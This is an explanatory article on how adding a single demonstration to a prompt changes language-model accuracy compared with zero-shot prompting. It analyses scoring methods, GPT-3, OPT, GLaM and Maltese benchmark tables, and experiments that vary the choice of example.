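# One-shot versus zero-shot prompting: when a single example in the prompt helps and when it hurts

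## What zero-shot and one-shot prompting are, and how to compare them

Zero-shot and one-shot prompting are two ways of giving a task to a language model, a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. The text that the user supplies is the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains no worked example of the task, and a one-shot prompt contains exactly one. Suppose the task is to sort film reviews into positive and negative. A zero-shot prompt could look like this:

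```
Is this film review positive or negative?

Review: The plot drags, but I would happily watch it again.
Sentiment:
```

The one-shot version puts another review, with its answer filled in, ahead of the same question:

```
Is this film review positive or negative?

Review: I want those two hours back.
Sentiment: negative

Review: The plot drags, but I would happily watch it again.
Sentiment:
```

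The added pair is a demonstration, which is an input with its answer. Many papers call it an exemplar, a shot or an in-context example. The review at the end, which the model has to label, is the test question. A prompt with k demonstrations is a k-shot prompt, and "few-shot" means any small number above one.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) defined the terms in roughly this way in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Their few-shot prompts typically held 10 to 100 demonstrations. They named the one-shot case separately because it resembles how people give tasks to one another. For example, someone who hires workers online to label data usually shows them one finished item. Later usage is looser. In *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026), "one-shot" means one example for each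 of two classes, so two demonstrations in total. It helps to check the number of demonstrations before comparing any two results.

Adding a demonstration takes only a few lines of text, but it can lower results as well as raise them. One demonstration raised average scores on all the text-writing tasks in *MELABenchv1* (2025), a Maltese benchmark. It did not consistently improve results on the chest X-ray questions in *MI-CXR* (2026), and it lowered the results of both models tested on a construction task in *BuildArena* (2025).

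### What changes, and in which model

Zero-shot and one-shot prompts differ only in the text ahead of the test question. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. When text in the prompt changes a model's answers without changing its weights, researchers call this in-context learning. Instructions can have this effect as well as demonstrations, and *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) extends the term to any context that makes the following text easier to predict. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting methods, points out that the model may not be learning a new skill, because a prompt may merely specify a task it can already do. For example, a model trained on thousands of film reviews does not need a demonstration such as "I want those two hours back" to tell praise from complaint. The demonstration may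 only narrow down what sort of labelling the user wants.

How much a prompt must narrow the possible responses depends on the model's training. Developers first train a base model only to predict text. Given a bare question, it may well produce another question, since lists of questions are common in its training data. Further training on requests and suitable responses turns it into an instruction-tuned model. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) proposed this kind of training to improve zero-shot performance, and tested it on types of task excluded from the tuning data. A reasoning model is trained further, usually by reinforcement learning (which rewards successful answers), to work through a problem at length before answering.

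*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model family with a base model and two descendants, "Instruct" and "Think". *Represented but misread* (2026) explains that the 7-billion-parameter versions of both descendants start from the same base, with Instruct tuned for conversation and Think for explicit reasoning. Readers would therefore learn little from a finding about how demonstrations affect "Olmo 3" unless they knew which version the experimenters prompted.

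### Two ways of reading off an answer

An experimenter also has to turn the model's output into a label, and there are two common methods.

The first compares probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. If x is the whole prompt and y a permitted label made up of tokens y₁ to yₘ, the score of the label is

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

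The experimenter computes this for "positive" and for "negative" and records the label with the higher score as the model's answer. Each term is zero or below, so a label with more tokens tends to score worse. The usual fix is to divide the score by the number of tokens. On three of their datasets, Brown and colleagues instead divided each answer's probability by its probability after a neutral string such as "Answer:", which removes some of the advantage of common phrases.

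In the second method, the model writes freely and a program looks for the answer in its output. Schulhoff and colleagues call this program an answer extractor. It may be a simple search for the first label, or for the last one if the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Sometimes the extractor is a second language model. A simple search can fail when the model gives a correct answer in words the search doesn't cover.

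The choice of method can decide whether a demonstration appears to help. For example, after the zero-shot prompt above, the model might give 6% probability to "positive", 4% to "negative" and the remaining 90% to other continuations, of which "mixed" is the most likely. The probability comparison gives "positive", which is correct. Under free writing, the model answers "mixed", which the experimenter marks wrong. If the demonstration raises the probabilities to 55% for "positive" and 40% for "negative", both methods give "positive". The demonstration therefore appears to help under free writing but not under the probability comparison, which excluded "mixed" from the start.

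*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) recommends probability comparison particularly for small models and base models, which may rank answers sensibly even when they write poorly. Having the model write its answer is closer to how people use chatbots, and it is often the only option, since many companies do not release their models' probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) therefore uses probability comparison for models with downloadable weights and generated text for closed ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a similar divide between how base models and models that have had further training are tested. So when a demonstration helps a chat model more than a base model, part of the difference may come from the scoring.

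### The one-shot gain and four questions about it

Let A₀ be a model's zero-shot accuracy on a set of test questions, and A₁(e) its accuracy on the same questions with demonstration e in the prompt. The one-shot gain is

G(e) = A₁(e) − A₀.

The gain is negative when the demonstration hurts. The e in brackets denotes the particular demonstration, since the gain depends on it as well as on the model and the task. With several demonstrations, we would also have to specify their order.

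The gain, G(e), is a net figure. If a demonstration corrects nine answers out of 100 and makes six right answers wrong, G(e) is 3 points, even though 15 answers changed. If we treat the 100 questions as a random sample, the standard error of that gain is about 3.9 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, the standard error falls to about 1.2 points.

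Researchers normally draw demonstrations from a candidate pool, a set of labelled examples such as a benchmark's training data. "Does one-shot prompting help?" can then mean any of four things:

1. Is the average of G(e) over the pool positive?
2. How widely does G(e) spread from one demonstration to another?
3. Is G(e) positive for the best single demonstration, used for every test question?
4. Is the gain positive when some rule picks a demonstration for each test question separately?

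An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A model has a zero-shot accuracy of 60%, and the pool contains five demonstrations.

| Demonstration | One-shot accuracy | One-shot gain |
|---|---|---|
| a | 52% | −8 points |
| b | 58% | −2 points |
| c | 63% | +3 points |
| d | 66% | +6 points |
| e | 71% | +11 points |

One-shot prompting helps by 2 points on average. Yet two of the five demonstrations hurt, so a user who picks one at random has a 40% chance of doing worse than with none. The gains span 19 points, with a standard deviation of about 6.5, which the mean alone would not show. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, found such changes of sign in real models, so it is worth asking for the spread as well as the mean.

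The best fixed demonstration gains 11 points. If the experimenter chose it by its score on these same test questions, that figure is probably somewhat too high, because the top score among several is usually due partly to chance. A fair estimate requires questions that weren't used to choose the demonstration.

The table doesn't show how accurate the model would be if the demonstration varied with the test question. A perfect selector would succeed whenever at least one of the five demonstrations led to the right answer, so it would reach at least 71%, and more if demonstration a worked on some reviews where demonstration e failed. A poor selector could fall below 52%. Choosing a demonstration at random for each question would give 62% on average, the same as the pool mean.

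Experiments differ in which of these quantities they measure, and papers often don't state which. Brown and colleagues drew demonstrations at random for every test question, so their one-shot scores estimate the pool average but not the spread. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) used one fixed example for all 300 of its incident narratives, which measures only that example's gain. The same study also chose the four most similar demonstrations for each narrative from a pool of 12 and compared them with four fixed ones. This is a sound test of selection, but it doesn't measure the one-shot gain because each prompt contained four demonstrations. Biderman and colleagues advise averaging over several selections of demonstrations, and an experimenter who does so can report the spread with little extra work.

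### What one demonstration can convey

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, separate four things that demonstrations may supply. The film review prompt contains all of them to some degree:

- The output format. The answer comes straight after "Sentiment:", in one lower-case word, with no explanation.
- The label space, meaning the set of answers that the task allows. "Negative" is one of them. A single demonstration shows only one label, so the model must get "positive" from the instruction or infer it.
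- The kind of input to expect. The texts are short, informal opinions about films, as opposed to news reports or product descriptions.
- The link between input and label. A complaint about wasted time goes with "negative".

A teacher would normally expect an example to show the link between input and label, but one pair leaves that link ambiguous. "I want those two hours back" is negative, but it is also short, written in the first person and about time, so the pair alone would also fit a rule based on any of those features. The link may also matter less than it seems, since Min and colleagues, mostly using 16 demonstrations, found that random labels did little harm.

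Some of this information can make the model's answers worse. A single demonstration labeled "negative" may make the model more likely to answer "negative", regardless of what the next review contains. A demonstration that is a one-line joke misrepresents the input if the test questions are long essays.

### Why the zero-shot wording sets the bar

An example can add only what the rest of the prompt leaves out. Schulhoff and colleagues give a one-shot prompt that consists of "Night: Noche" followed by "Morning:". Only the example shows that the task is to translate from English into Spanish. Without it, the prompt is just "Morning:", which nobody could answer as intended. The one-shot prompt would therefore do enormously better, but mostly because the zero-shot prompt has no instruction. The same example would add far less to a zero-shot prompt that began "Translate into Spanish".

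Brown and colleagues called some zero-shot tasks "unfairly hard" because the request can be unclear even to a person. Someone asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, for example, could not be sure which columns to include. Not all of their own comparisons isolated the effect of the example. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, their one-shot prompt used a fill-in-the-blank format and their zero-shot prompt used a different one. A cleaner test keeps the instruction and layout identical in both prompts, so that only the example differs.

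Even then, the comparison depends on the quality of the instruction, because a better instruction may not help both prompts equally. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports that improved instructions helped less in the one-shot setting, and attributes this to the demonstration already specifying part of the task. In the invented case above, suppose a clearer instruction raises zero-shot accuracy from 60% to 66% and average one-shot accuracy from 62% to 64%. Both prompts improve, but the mean gain from adding an example falls from 2 points to −2.

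The layout of the question can also change the zero-shot baseline. An experimenter may give a multiple-choice question alone and score the full text of each answer, or list the options under letters and score the letters. Biderman and colleagues compared the two layouts without demonstrations, and some models' accuracies on the same benchmark differed by more than 20 points. If a one-shot result falls between two such baselines, whether the example appears to help or hurt depends on which baseline is used.

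*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this sensitivity to probability scoring and rigid answer matching rather than to the model. It finds that accuracy varies far less across wordings when a second model judges whether an answer is right. A low zero-shot score may therefore mean that the instruction was unclear or that the extractor missed correct answers. An example that sets the answer format will raise the score in either case, so the simplest way to tell which it was is to read a sample of the zero-shot outputs.

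## What benchmark tables show across datasets and model sizes

Brown and colleagues tested eight versions of GPT-3, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and published zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot scores for each. Readers can therefore calculate the one-shot gain for each task and model size. These base models from 2020 are far weaker than current ones, but the results are still useful for finding patterns because one team tested all 51 tasks with the same set of methods.

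### The largest GPT-3 model, task by task

One demonstration raised the largest model's score on 42 of the 51 tasks, lowered it on seven and left it unchanged on two. The table shows a selection of these tasks, with the number of demonstrations in the few-shot prompt in brackets.

| Task | What the model has to do | Zero-shot | One-shot | One-shot gain | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | Add two numbers | 34.2 | 65.5 | +31.3 | 80.4 (50) |
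| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a passage | 60.5 | 76.7 | +16.2 | 77.5 (32) |
| WebQuestions | Answer a factual question from memory | 14.4 | 25.3 | +10.9 | 41.5 (64) |
| DROP | Answer questions on a passage, often with numbers | 23.6 | 34.3 | +10.7 | 36.5 (20) |
| TriviaQA | Answer a trivia question from memory | 64.3 | 68.0 | +3.7 | 71.2 (64) |
| RACE-h | Answer high-school English exam questions | 45.5 | 45.9 | +0.4 | 46.8 (10) |
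| ReCoRD | Fill a gap in a statement about a news story | 90.2 | 90.2 | 0.0 | 89.0 (32) |
| PIQA | Apply common sense about physical objects | 81.0 | 80.5 | −0.5 | 82.3 (50) |
| HellaSwag | Pick the best ending for a text | 78.9 | 78.1 | −0.8 | 79.3 (20) |
| ANLI, round 1 | Judge whether a statement follows from a passage | 34.6 | 32.0 | −2.6 | 36.8 (50) |
| LAMBADA | Predict the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | −3.7 | 86.4 (15) |
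| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect | 91.0 | 87.0 | −4.0 | 92.0 (32) |

All figures are percentages of correct answers except those for DROP, which are F1 scores. F1 gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the reference answer.

Some of the losses could easily be noise. The COPA test had only 100 questions, so a four-point loss is a net loss of four correct answers. Random guessing would score about 33% on the first round of ANLI, and GPT-3 stayed within two points of that with or without a demonstration. The losses on HellaSwag and PIQA are smaller but harder to attribute to noise, because all eight models did worse with one demonstration on both tasks, by 0.5 to 1.2 points on HellaSwag and 0.3 to 1.7 points on PIQA. The models shared test questions and training data, so their results are not independent, but they suggest that a demonstration can lower scores slightly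 but consistently on some tasks.

The few-shot scores had an advantage over the one-shot scores because, where a dataset had a separate development set, Brown and colleagues tried several numbers of demonstrations on it and used the best number for the final test. Even so, more demonstrations did not always help. On the harder set of school science questions in the ARC benchmark, the largest model scored 51.4% with no demonstration, 53.2% with one and 51.5% with 50.

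### Comparisons in which the format changed too

LAMBADA is the clearest apparent case of harm in the table. The score fell from 76.2% to 72.5% with one demonstration, then rose to 86.4% with 15. Only the prompts with demonstrations used the fill-in-the-blank format, so the initial drop may also reflect the change in format. Brown and colleagues chose that format because nothing in an ordinary passage indicates that the answer should be exactly one word.

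The loss of 3.7 points thus combines the effects of the blank and the demonstration. To separate them, we would need a score for the blank format with no demonstration, which the published results don't include. Brown and colleagues report that the blank format with one demonstration did worse than the zero-shot prompt at every model size. They suggest that the models need several examples to recognise the pattern. This fits the few-shot results, in which the four largest models beat their zero-shot scores by 9 to 11 points. But these results don't show whether one demonstration would hurt if the format stayed the same.

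The translation prompts also differed in format, but there the one-shot scores were higher. The zero-shot prompt was a question ("What is the French translation of…"), while the one-shot prompt put an equals sign between a sentence and its translation. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. The largest model's BLEU score rose by an average of 7.6 points across six language directions, ranging from 1.6 points for English to German to 18.7 for Romanian to English. Some of this gain may be due to the change in format rather than the added example.

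Two further tasks have figures that look wrong. WiC asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so random guessing would score 50%. All eight models scored exactly 0% zero-shot and about 50% one-shot. The scoring method is the likely reason. The sample WiC prompt from Brown and colleagues, like their prompts for trivia questions, has one target answer and no wrong option to compare it with. If the models had to write "yes" or "no" rather than choose between them, they may have written something else every time in the zero-shot test. One demonstration would then have raised the score by about 50 points without making the models better at judging meanings. On MultiRC, a reading task, the zero-shot and one-shot scores are identical to the last digit for all eight models, which suggests that both columns report the same run.

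Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, also had doubts about these two tasks. They built a family of models at Meta to match GPT-3 in size and used its prompts and test set-up. They call GPT-3's WiC figures questionable and could not reproduce its MultiRC results through OpenAI's interface. They left both tasks out of their averages.

### Does the gain grow with model size?

Brown and colleagues observed that the gaps between zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot scores often grow with model size. They took this as a possible sign that larger models are better at learning from the prompt. A count of their published scores seems at first to support this. The three numbers in each cell of the second and third columns below count the tasks on which one demonstration raised the score, left it unchanged and lowered it.

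| Parameters | All 51 tasks | 27 more comparable tasks | Mean gain, 7 written-answer tasks | Mean gain, 16 fixed-option tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 21 / 5 / 25 | 12 / 0 / 15 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| 350 million | 29 / 5 / 17 | 16 / 0 / 11 | +2.1 | −0.7 |
| 760 million | 30 / 5 / 16 | 12 / 0 / 15 | +3.2 | −0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 36 / 6 / 9 | 19 / 1 / 7 | +3.7 | +0.3 |
| 2.7 billion | 36 / 6 / 9 | 17 / 3 / 7 | +3.9 | +0.1 |
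| 6.7 billion | 38 / 5 / 8 | 19 / 1 / 7 | +5.3 | +0.5 |
| 13 billion | 39 / 2 / 10 | 17 / 1 / 9 | +5.8 | −0.1 |
| 175 billion | 42 / 2 / 7 | 20 / 1 / 6 | +6.3 | +0.5 |

Over all 51 tasks, the number that improved doubles from the smallest model to the largest. But this count includes LAMBADA, the six translation tasks, WiC and MultiRC. It also includes 15 artificial tasks in arithmetic and unscrambling words. The small models could hardly do most of these at all, so seeing how to set out the answer could help them little. On three-digit addition, for example, every model below 13 billion parameters scored under 1% with or without a demonstration.

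The third column leaves out these 24 tasks, and most of the trend disappears without them. The 13-billion-parameter model improved on 17 of the remaining 27 tasks, fewer than the model a tenth of its size. The smallest model's figures may also be unreliable. Its one-shot and few-shot scores are identical on 21 tasks, not counting tasks where both are zero. The other models show no such pattern, so someone probably copied one set of results into the other column. Without the smallest model, the number of tasks that improved, out of 27, goes from 16 to 20 across the remaining models, with a dip to 12 in between.

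One demonstration helped more consistently when the model wrote its own answer than when the experimenters compared the probabilities of fixed options. Seven of the 27 tasks (three sets of factual questions and four reading tasks) require a written answer, and one demonstration improved all of them at all five model sizes from 1.3 billion parameters upwards, for 35 gains out of 35. Another 16 tasks use fixed options, and at the same five sizes they showed 42 gains, 33 losses and 5 ties. The remaining four, including BoolQ, ask for a short label and do not fit neatly into either group.

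We would expect this if the demonstration mainly shows what an answer should look like. As the film review example showed, an answer in the wrong form lowers the score only when the model writes freely. On HellaSwag, the prompt is ordinary text and the options are possible next sentences, so the task is already close to what a base model learned to do in training. The demonstration therefore adds little information about the format, and it puts unrelated text before the test item.

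The gain from one example also depends on what the zero-shot prompt already contains. CoQA is a reading task built on conversations, so even a "zero-shot" prompt can contain several earlier questions about the same passage, along with their answers. The largest model gained only 2.5 points on CoQA, compared with 10.7 on DROP, where the sample prompt has just a passage and one question.

On the written-answer tasks, the mean gain from a single example rises with every step up in model size, from 0.2 points to 6.3. On the fixed-option tasks, it moves from slightly below zero to roughly zero, with no steady rise after 1.3 billion parameters.

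Even the surviving trend may not mean that large models learn more from a demonstration. On WebQuestions, the gain from one demonstration grew from 3.0 points at 350 million parameters to 10.9 points at 175 billion, but the score was multiplied by between 1.8 and 2.3 at every size in that range. If a demonstration roughly doubles a model's score, the gain in points will grow with size simply because larger models know more to begin with. Brown and colleagues suggest that this dataset's questions or answer style were unusual for GPT-3. One demonstration could help with an unfamiliar answer style at any model size.

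### A plainer prompt for French

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, repeated the French-to-English test on two OpenAI models, Babbage and Curie, to find out how much of GPT-3's gain in translation came from its prompts. They first used OpenAI's published format, then a plainer one that labels the French sentence "French:" and the translation "English:". The scores are in BLEU points.

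| Format and model | Zero-shot | One-shot | Ten-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI format, Babbage | 15.9 | 21.8 | 25.1 |
| OpenAI format, Curie | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Plain format, Babbage | 23.5 | 18.0 | 24.1 |
| Plain format, Curie | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |

One demonstration raised the scores by 5.9 and 5.4 points with OpenAI's format and lowered them by 5.5 and 5.7 points with the plain format. The plain format is the better test of a demonstration because its zero-shot and one-shot prompts used the same labels. If Reynolds and McDonell copied OpenAI's format exactly, their zero-shot prompt in that format was a question and their one-shot prompt used an equals sign.

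Rewording the zero-shot prompt also helped more than adding a demonstration to the original. Replacing OpenAI's question with the plain labels raised Babbage's score by 7.6 points and Curie's by 14.6. A third zero-shot prompt, which introduced the translation as the work of a "masterful French translator", scored 26.5 with Babbage and 32.9 with Curie. Reynolds and McDonell conclude that GPT-3 could already translate, and that OpenAI's demonstrations mostly indicated which task to perform, which a better zero-shot prompt could do just as well.

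That would explain why a demonstration might add nothing, but not why it did harm. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and found what they call semantic contamination, in which the model treated the content of the demonstration as relevant to the new sentence, as if both belonged to one continuous story. In an invented example, the demonstration is about a minister who resigns and the test sentence means "He will speak tomorrow". A model that treats them as one text may write "The minister will speak tomorrow". This is a reasonable guess for a program trained to continue documents, since neighbouring sentences in a document usually share a subject.

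With ten demonstrations, both models returned to about their zero-shot level. This result fits the diagnosis because ten sentences on unrelated subjects look much more like a list of separate exercises than two do. Reynolds and McDonell therefore recommend either using many examples or adding words that make clear the examples are independent.

The evidence is thin, though. It comes from one language pair and two models, and the paper doesn't say how many translations were contaminated. Reynolds and McDonell report seeing the same effect in other tasks with few demonstrations, but they publish no scores for them. They also failed to match some of the original results. Brown and colleagues had reported a one-shot score of 31.6 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, which Reynolds and McDonell believed to be Babbage, but the rerun gave 21.8. They suggest that OpenAI may have changed its service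 or used settings it did not publish. Still, the experiment shows that whether a single demonstration helps or hurts can depend on the prompt around it, even for the same model and task.

### Other model families

The effect of a demonstration can differ between models of similar size, even on the same task. Zhang and colleagues found broadly similar average scores for OPT and GPT-3 in all three settings, but large differences on single tasks. In one of their own tests, the model had to say whether a statement was racist or sexist. One demonstration raised the F1 score of the largest OPT model from 0.667 to 0.713 but lowered that of OpenAI's GPT-3 Davinci from 0.628 to 0.616. (F1 in classification combines the share of flagged statements that are truly hateful with the share of hateful statements that the model flags.) With several demonstrations and the same yes/no question, OPT rose to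 0.759 while Davinci fell to 0.354.

Zhang and colleagues offer two possible reasons for OPT's lead on this test. OpenAI may have added safety controls to the version of Davinci that it sold, and OPT's training data included a great deal of unmoderated discussion from Reddit. Neither reason has much to do with the example in the prompt. Davinci's loss of 0.012 is also too small to be strong evidence.

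Google's GLaM is larger than GPT-3 but uses only part of its network for each token. *GLaM* (2021) reports zero-shot and one-shot results on many of the same tasks as GPT-3, including 18 that test factual knowledge, text completion, pronouns, common sense or reading. Adding one example to the prompt raised 16 of these scores and lowered two. Both losses were on tests of working out what a pronoun refers to. Winograd fell from 87.2% to 83.9%, and the harder WinoGrande fell from 73.5% to 73.1%. GPT-3's scores on both tests had risen with one example.

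On several other tasks, a single example lowered GPT-3's scores but raised GLaM's. GLaM gained 0.2 points on HellaSwag and 1.0 on PIQA, the two tasks on which every GPT-3 model lost points. Its LAMBADA score rose from 64.2% to 80.9%, while GPT-3's fell. The consistent GPT-3 losses may therefore be due to those models or their prompts rather than a fixed property of the tasks.

BoolQ shows how much the effect of one example can depend on a model's zero-shot score. With one example, GPT-3 gained 16.2 points, while GLaM fell from 83.1% to 82.8%. But GLaM's zero-shot score was already higher than GPT-3's score with 32 examples. Zhang and colleagues note that the zero-shot scores of GPT-3 and OPT on BoolQ stay close to the score from always giving the more common answer. The example may have corrected a problem in GPT-3 that GLaM did not have.

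With one example in the prompt, GLaM improved on all seven written-answer tasks, as the larger GPT-3 models did, although some of its gains were under one point.

### Maltese: writing and classifying

*MELABenchv1* extends the comparison to newer models and to a language that was scarce in most of their training data. Kurt Micallef and Claudia Borg tested 55 models, both base and instruction-tuned, with 300 million to 15 billion parameters. Their one-shot prompt added an example before the zero-shot prompt and kept the same template, which avoided the change of format that spoils the LAMBADA comparison. They ran ten tasks in both settings, but an eleventh had no spare examples to use as demonstrations.

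Adding one example to the prompt raised average scores on all five writing tasks, which covered translation into Maltese, summaries, headlines and turning data into sentences. Results on the five classification tasks were mixed. Instruction-tuned models improved clearly on sentiment and one set of topic labels, but average scores fell slightly on the other three topic tasks, which covered Bible verses, news categories and European Union laws.

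Both the division and the scoring match those in the GPT-3 results. Micallef and Borg graded the text the models wrote in the first group and compared the probabilities of the permitted labels in the second. On the writing tasks, a demonstration in Maltese may also prompt the model to write in Maltese, which it can't do when the labels are fixed. Micallef and Borg suggest that examples prime a model for the language better than instructions do. When they translated the English instructions into Maltese, performance generally got worse, and more so in the one-shot setting.

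These averages exclude two model families, mT0 and BLOOMZ, which Micallef and Borg left out of the comparison because one demonstration made them worse. They attribute this to both families having been tuned on instructions without demonstrations. The two families account for nine of the 55 models, and mT0 was among the best performers without a demonstration. The finding that one example helps with writing in Maltese therefore applies only to the remaining models.

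Adding one example made almost no difference when models classified European Union laws or summarized EU legal documents. The inputs for both tasks are long, and the software cut them to fit the models' limits. A long legal document used as the example leaves less room for the test document, so part of either may be missing from the prompt.

### What an average over demonstrations leaves out

These comparisons are good for finding patterns across tasks and models that a single experiment with one dataset could not reveal. For example, the advantage for written answers appears in the GPT-3, GLaM and Maltese results, which come from different teams and different sets of prompts.

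Benchmark tables are much less informative about the demonstration itself. Most of the GPT-3 one-shot scores are averages over many random demonstrations. The 2.5-point gain on CoQA could mean that nearly every demonstration helped a little, or that half of them added 10 points and the other half took away 5. The difference matters to someone who has to write a single prompt and use it for every question.

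For two tasks, MultiRC and the pronoun test WSC, the researchers used the same examples for every question. The largest model's gain of 3.8 points on WSC therefore comes from a single example, and another might have produced a loss. Neither reusing an example nor drawing a new one for each question shows how much the choice of example matters. Measuring that requires repeating the whole test with a different example each time, while keeping the model, instruction, format and test questions the same.

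## Experiments that change only the example

Schoch and Ji ran repeated tests of this kind with eight models and eight datasets, although they mainly wanted to know how many examples a prompt should contain. Earlier studies had recommended four or eight because average accuracy levelled off around there. Schoch and Ji suspected that this advice might depend on which examples were used and in what order.

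### Twenty examples, shuffled twenty times

There are far too many possible selections and orders to test them all. Schoch and Ji therefore used Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates an average from random samples. For each model and dataset, they followed these steps:

1. Draw 20 examples at random from the training data.
2. Shuffle them.
3. Measure accuracy with no example in the prompt, then with the first example, then with the first two, and so on up to all 20.
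4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are results for 20 shuffles.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with new examples, for five draws in total.

This gives 100 shuffles. Each shuffle is used to build prompts with up to 20 examples, including one prompt with a single example, so every model has 100 one-shot scores per dataset to compare with its zero-shot score.

The eight base models were Pythia (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters), OPT (350 million and 1.3 billion), GPT-Neo (1.3 and 2.7 billion) and Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion). In six of the datasets, the model judges how two pieces of text relate. MNLI, RTE and WNLI test whether one sentence follows from another, QNLI tests whether a sentence answers a question, and MRPC and QQP test whether two texts mean the same. The other two datasets are SST-2, which consists of film reviews, and HellaSwag. To keep the number of runs manageable, Schoch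 and Ji tested each prompt on 256 questions from the dataset's validation set, except for WNLI, which has only 71.

On average, accuracy rose mainly over the first eight examples and then levelled off, as earlier studies had found. In individual shuffles, however, it jumped up and down all the way to 20 examples. In some, it fell with the very first example, so Schoch and Ji looked at the one-shot scores separately.

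Schoch and Ji present these scores as scatter plots, one for each model and dataset. Each plot has a group of 20 blue points for each of the five draws, each showing the accuracy with one example in the prompt. Red points mark the zero-shot accuracy. For nearly all models and datasets, some examples raise accuracy well above the zero-shot level and others lower it well below. They conclude that whether one example beats none depends on the example, contrary to earlier advice that even an example with a random label is better than nothing.

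### How much of the spread could be chance?

Schoch and Ji publish no table of the one-shot scores and no significance tests for them. The estimates below of how much the points would scatter by chance are not from their paper.

The 100 points in a plot represent only about 64 distinct examples. In 20 shuffles of 20 examples, the chance that a given example never comes first is (19/20)²⁰, or about 36%. About 13 of the 20 therefore come first at least once, which makes about 64 over five draws. The remaining points repeat earlier prompts, but 64 examples are plenty for estimating a spread.

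The small number of test questions is a bigger problem. Suppose a demonstration changes whether the model is right on a share d of n questions, correcting roughly as many answers as it spoils. The standard error of the one-shot gain is about √(d/n). With d = 20%, that is 2.8 points for n = 256 and 5.3 points for WNLI's 71 questions, where a single question is worth 1.4 points.

If all 64 demonstrations had a true gain of zero, roughly half the plotted scores would still lie above the zero-shot score and half below. If the errors were independent, the best and worst examples would typically be about 4.7 standard errors apart, which is 13 percentage points with 256 questions and 25 on WNLI. So finding scores on both sides of the zero-shot score is not enough to show that some examples help and others hurt.

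The errors are probably not independent, because many demonstrations may change the same answers, for instance by pushing the model towards the same label. Chance would then move the points up or down together and spread them less. But a small model that can only guess on a task may change far more than 20% of its answers from one demonstration to the next, which would increase the noise.

Noise matters more when the observed spread is small, because the variances add. If the measured gains had a standard deviation of 6 points, removing noise of 2.8 points would leave a true spread of √(6² − 2.8²), or about 5.3 points. If the measured standard deviation were 3 points, the true spread would be only about 1 point.

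Testing the same examples again on fresh questions would show whether the differences are real. If they are, the examples that did best the first time should do well again. The correlation between the two sets of scores would be about 0.8 in the case with a spread of 6 points and about 0.1 in the case with a spread of 3. Most of the datasets have enough unused questions for this. MNLI, for example, has about 9,800 questions in its validation set. But WNLI has no unused questions, and RTE has only 21.

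For each pair of model and dataset, Schoch and Ji ran about 512,000 test prompts (100 shuffles, 20 steps and 256 questions), but only a twentieth of them had one example. With the same number of prompts, they could have tested 64 single examples on 8,000 MNLI questions each, which would have cut the standard error to about half a point. Their design makes sense for studying how many examples to use, but it gives a rather imprecise estimate of the one-shot gain.

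### Single examples tested on many more questions

Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They used nearly all of the MNLI and QNLI validation sets, about 9,700 and 5,300 questions, as well as SciTail, in which the model judges whether a science statement follows from a text. For each label, they tried ten different single examples.

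Llama 3.1 8B got its best one-shot results from examples in which the second text followed from the first. Compared with zero-shot prompting, these examples raised its average F1 score from 0.771 to 0.822 on QNLI, from 0.634 to 0.686 on MNLI and from 0.782 to 0.865 on SciTail. The published confidence intervals imply that scores varied between examples with a standard deviation of 1.4 to 2 points. If 20% of answers changed, the standard error on MNLI would be only about 0.5 points, so most of this variation is probably real. Even so, the published test results (p = .005 with ten examples) imply that all ten examples beat the zero-shot score on each of the three datasets.

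The smaller Llama 3.2 3B was much more sensitive to the choice of example. On MNLI its average score rose from 0.395 to 0.454, with a standard deviation between examples of about 5.6 points, and at least one of the ten examples did worse than no example. The figures for both models are favorable because they come from the label that worked best, and examples with other labels generally did worse. The one-shot prompt also had a slightly different instruction from the zero-shot prompt. Still, the Llama 3.1 results show that every example of a given kind can move a model's score in the same direction.

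Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, report scores separately for each example. A 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about videos, and Llama 3.1 8B judged whether its answers matched the reference answers. They used the same five examples, one per prompt, for two test sets. All five came from the training data of the NExT-QA dataset.

| Example | Gain on NExT-QA (zero-shot 55.1%) | Gain on MSVD-QA (zero-shot 77.7%) |
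|---|---|---|
| S1 | +16.1 | −4.6 |
| S2 | +3.6 | −0.8 |
| S3 | +3.3 | +1.0 |
| S4 | −2.1 | −12.7 |
| S5 | +8.5 | +0.3 |
| Mean | +5.9 | −3.4 |

Ahmad and colleagues drew S1 first, for a pilot. If they had stopped there, they would have reported a 16-point gain on NExT-QA. Over all five examples, the mean gain was 5.9 points, with a standard deviation of 6.8. Five examples are too few to distinguish that gain from zero (p = 0.13), and adding test questions would not fix this because the uncertainty comes from the choice of examples.

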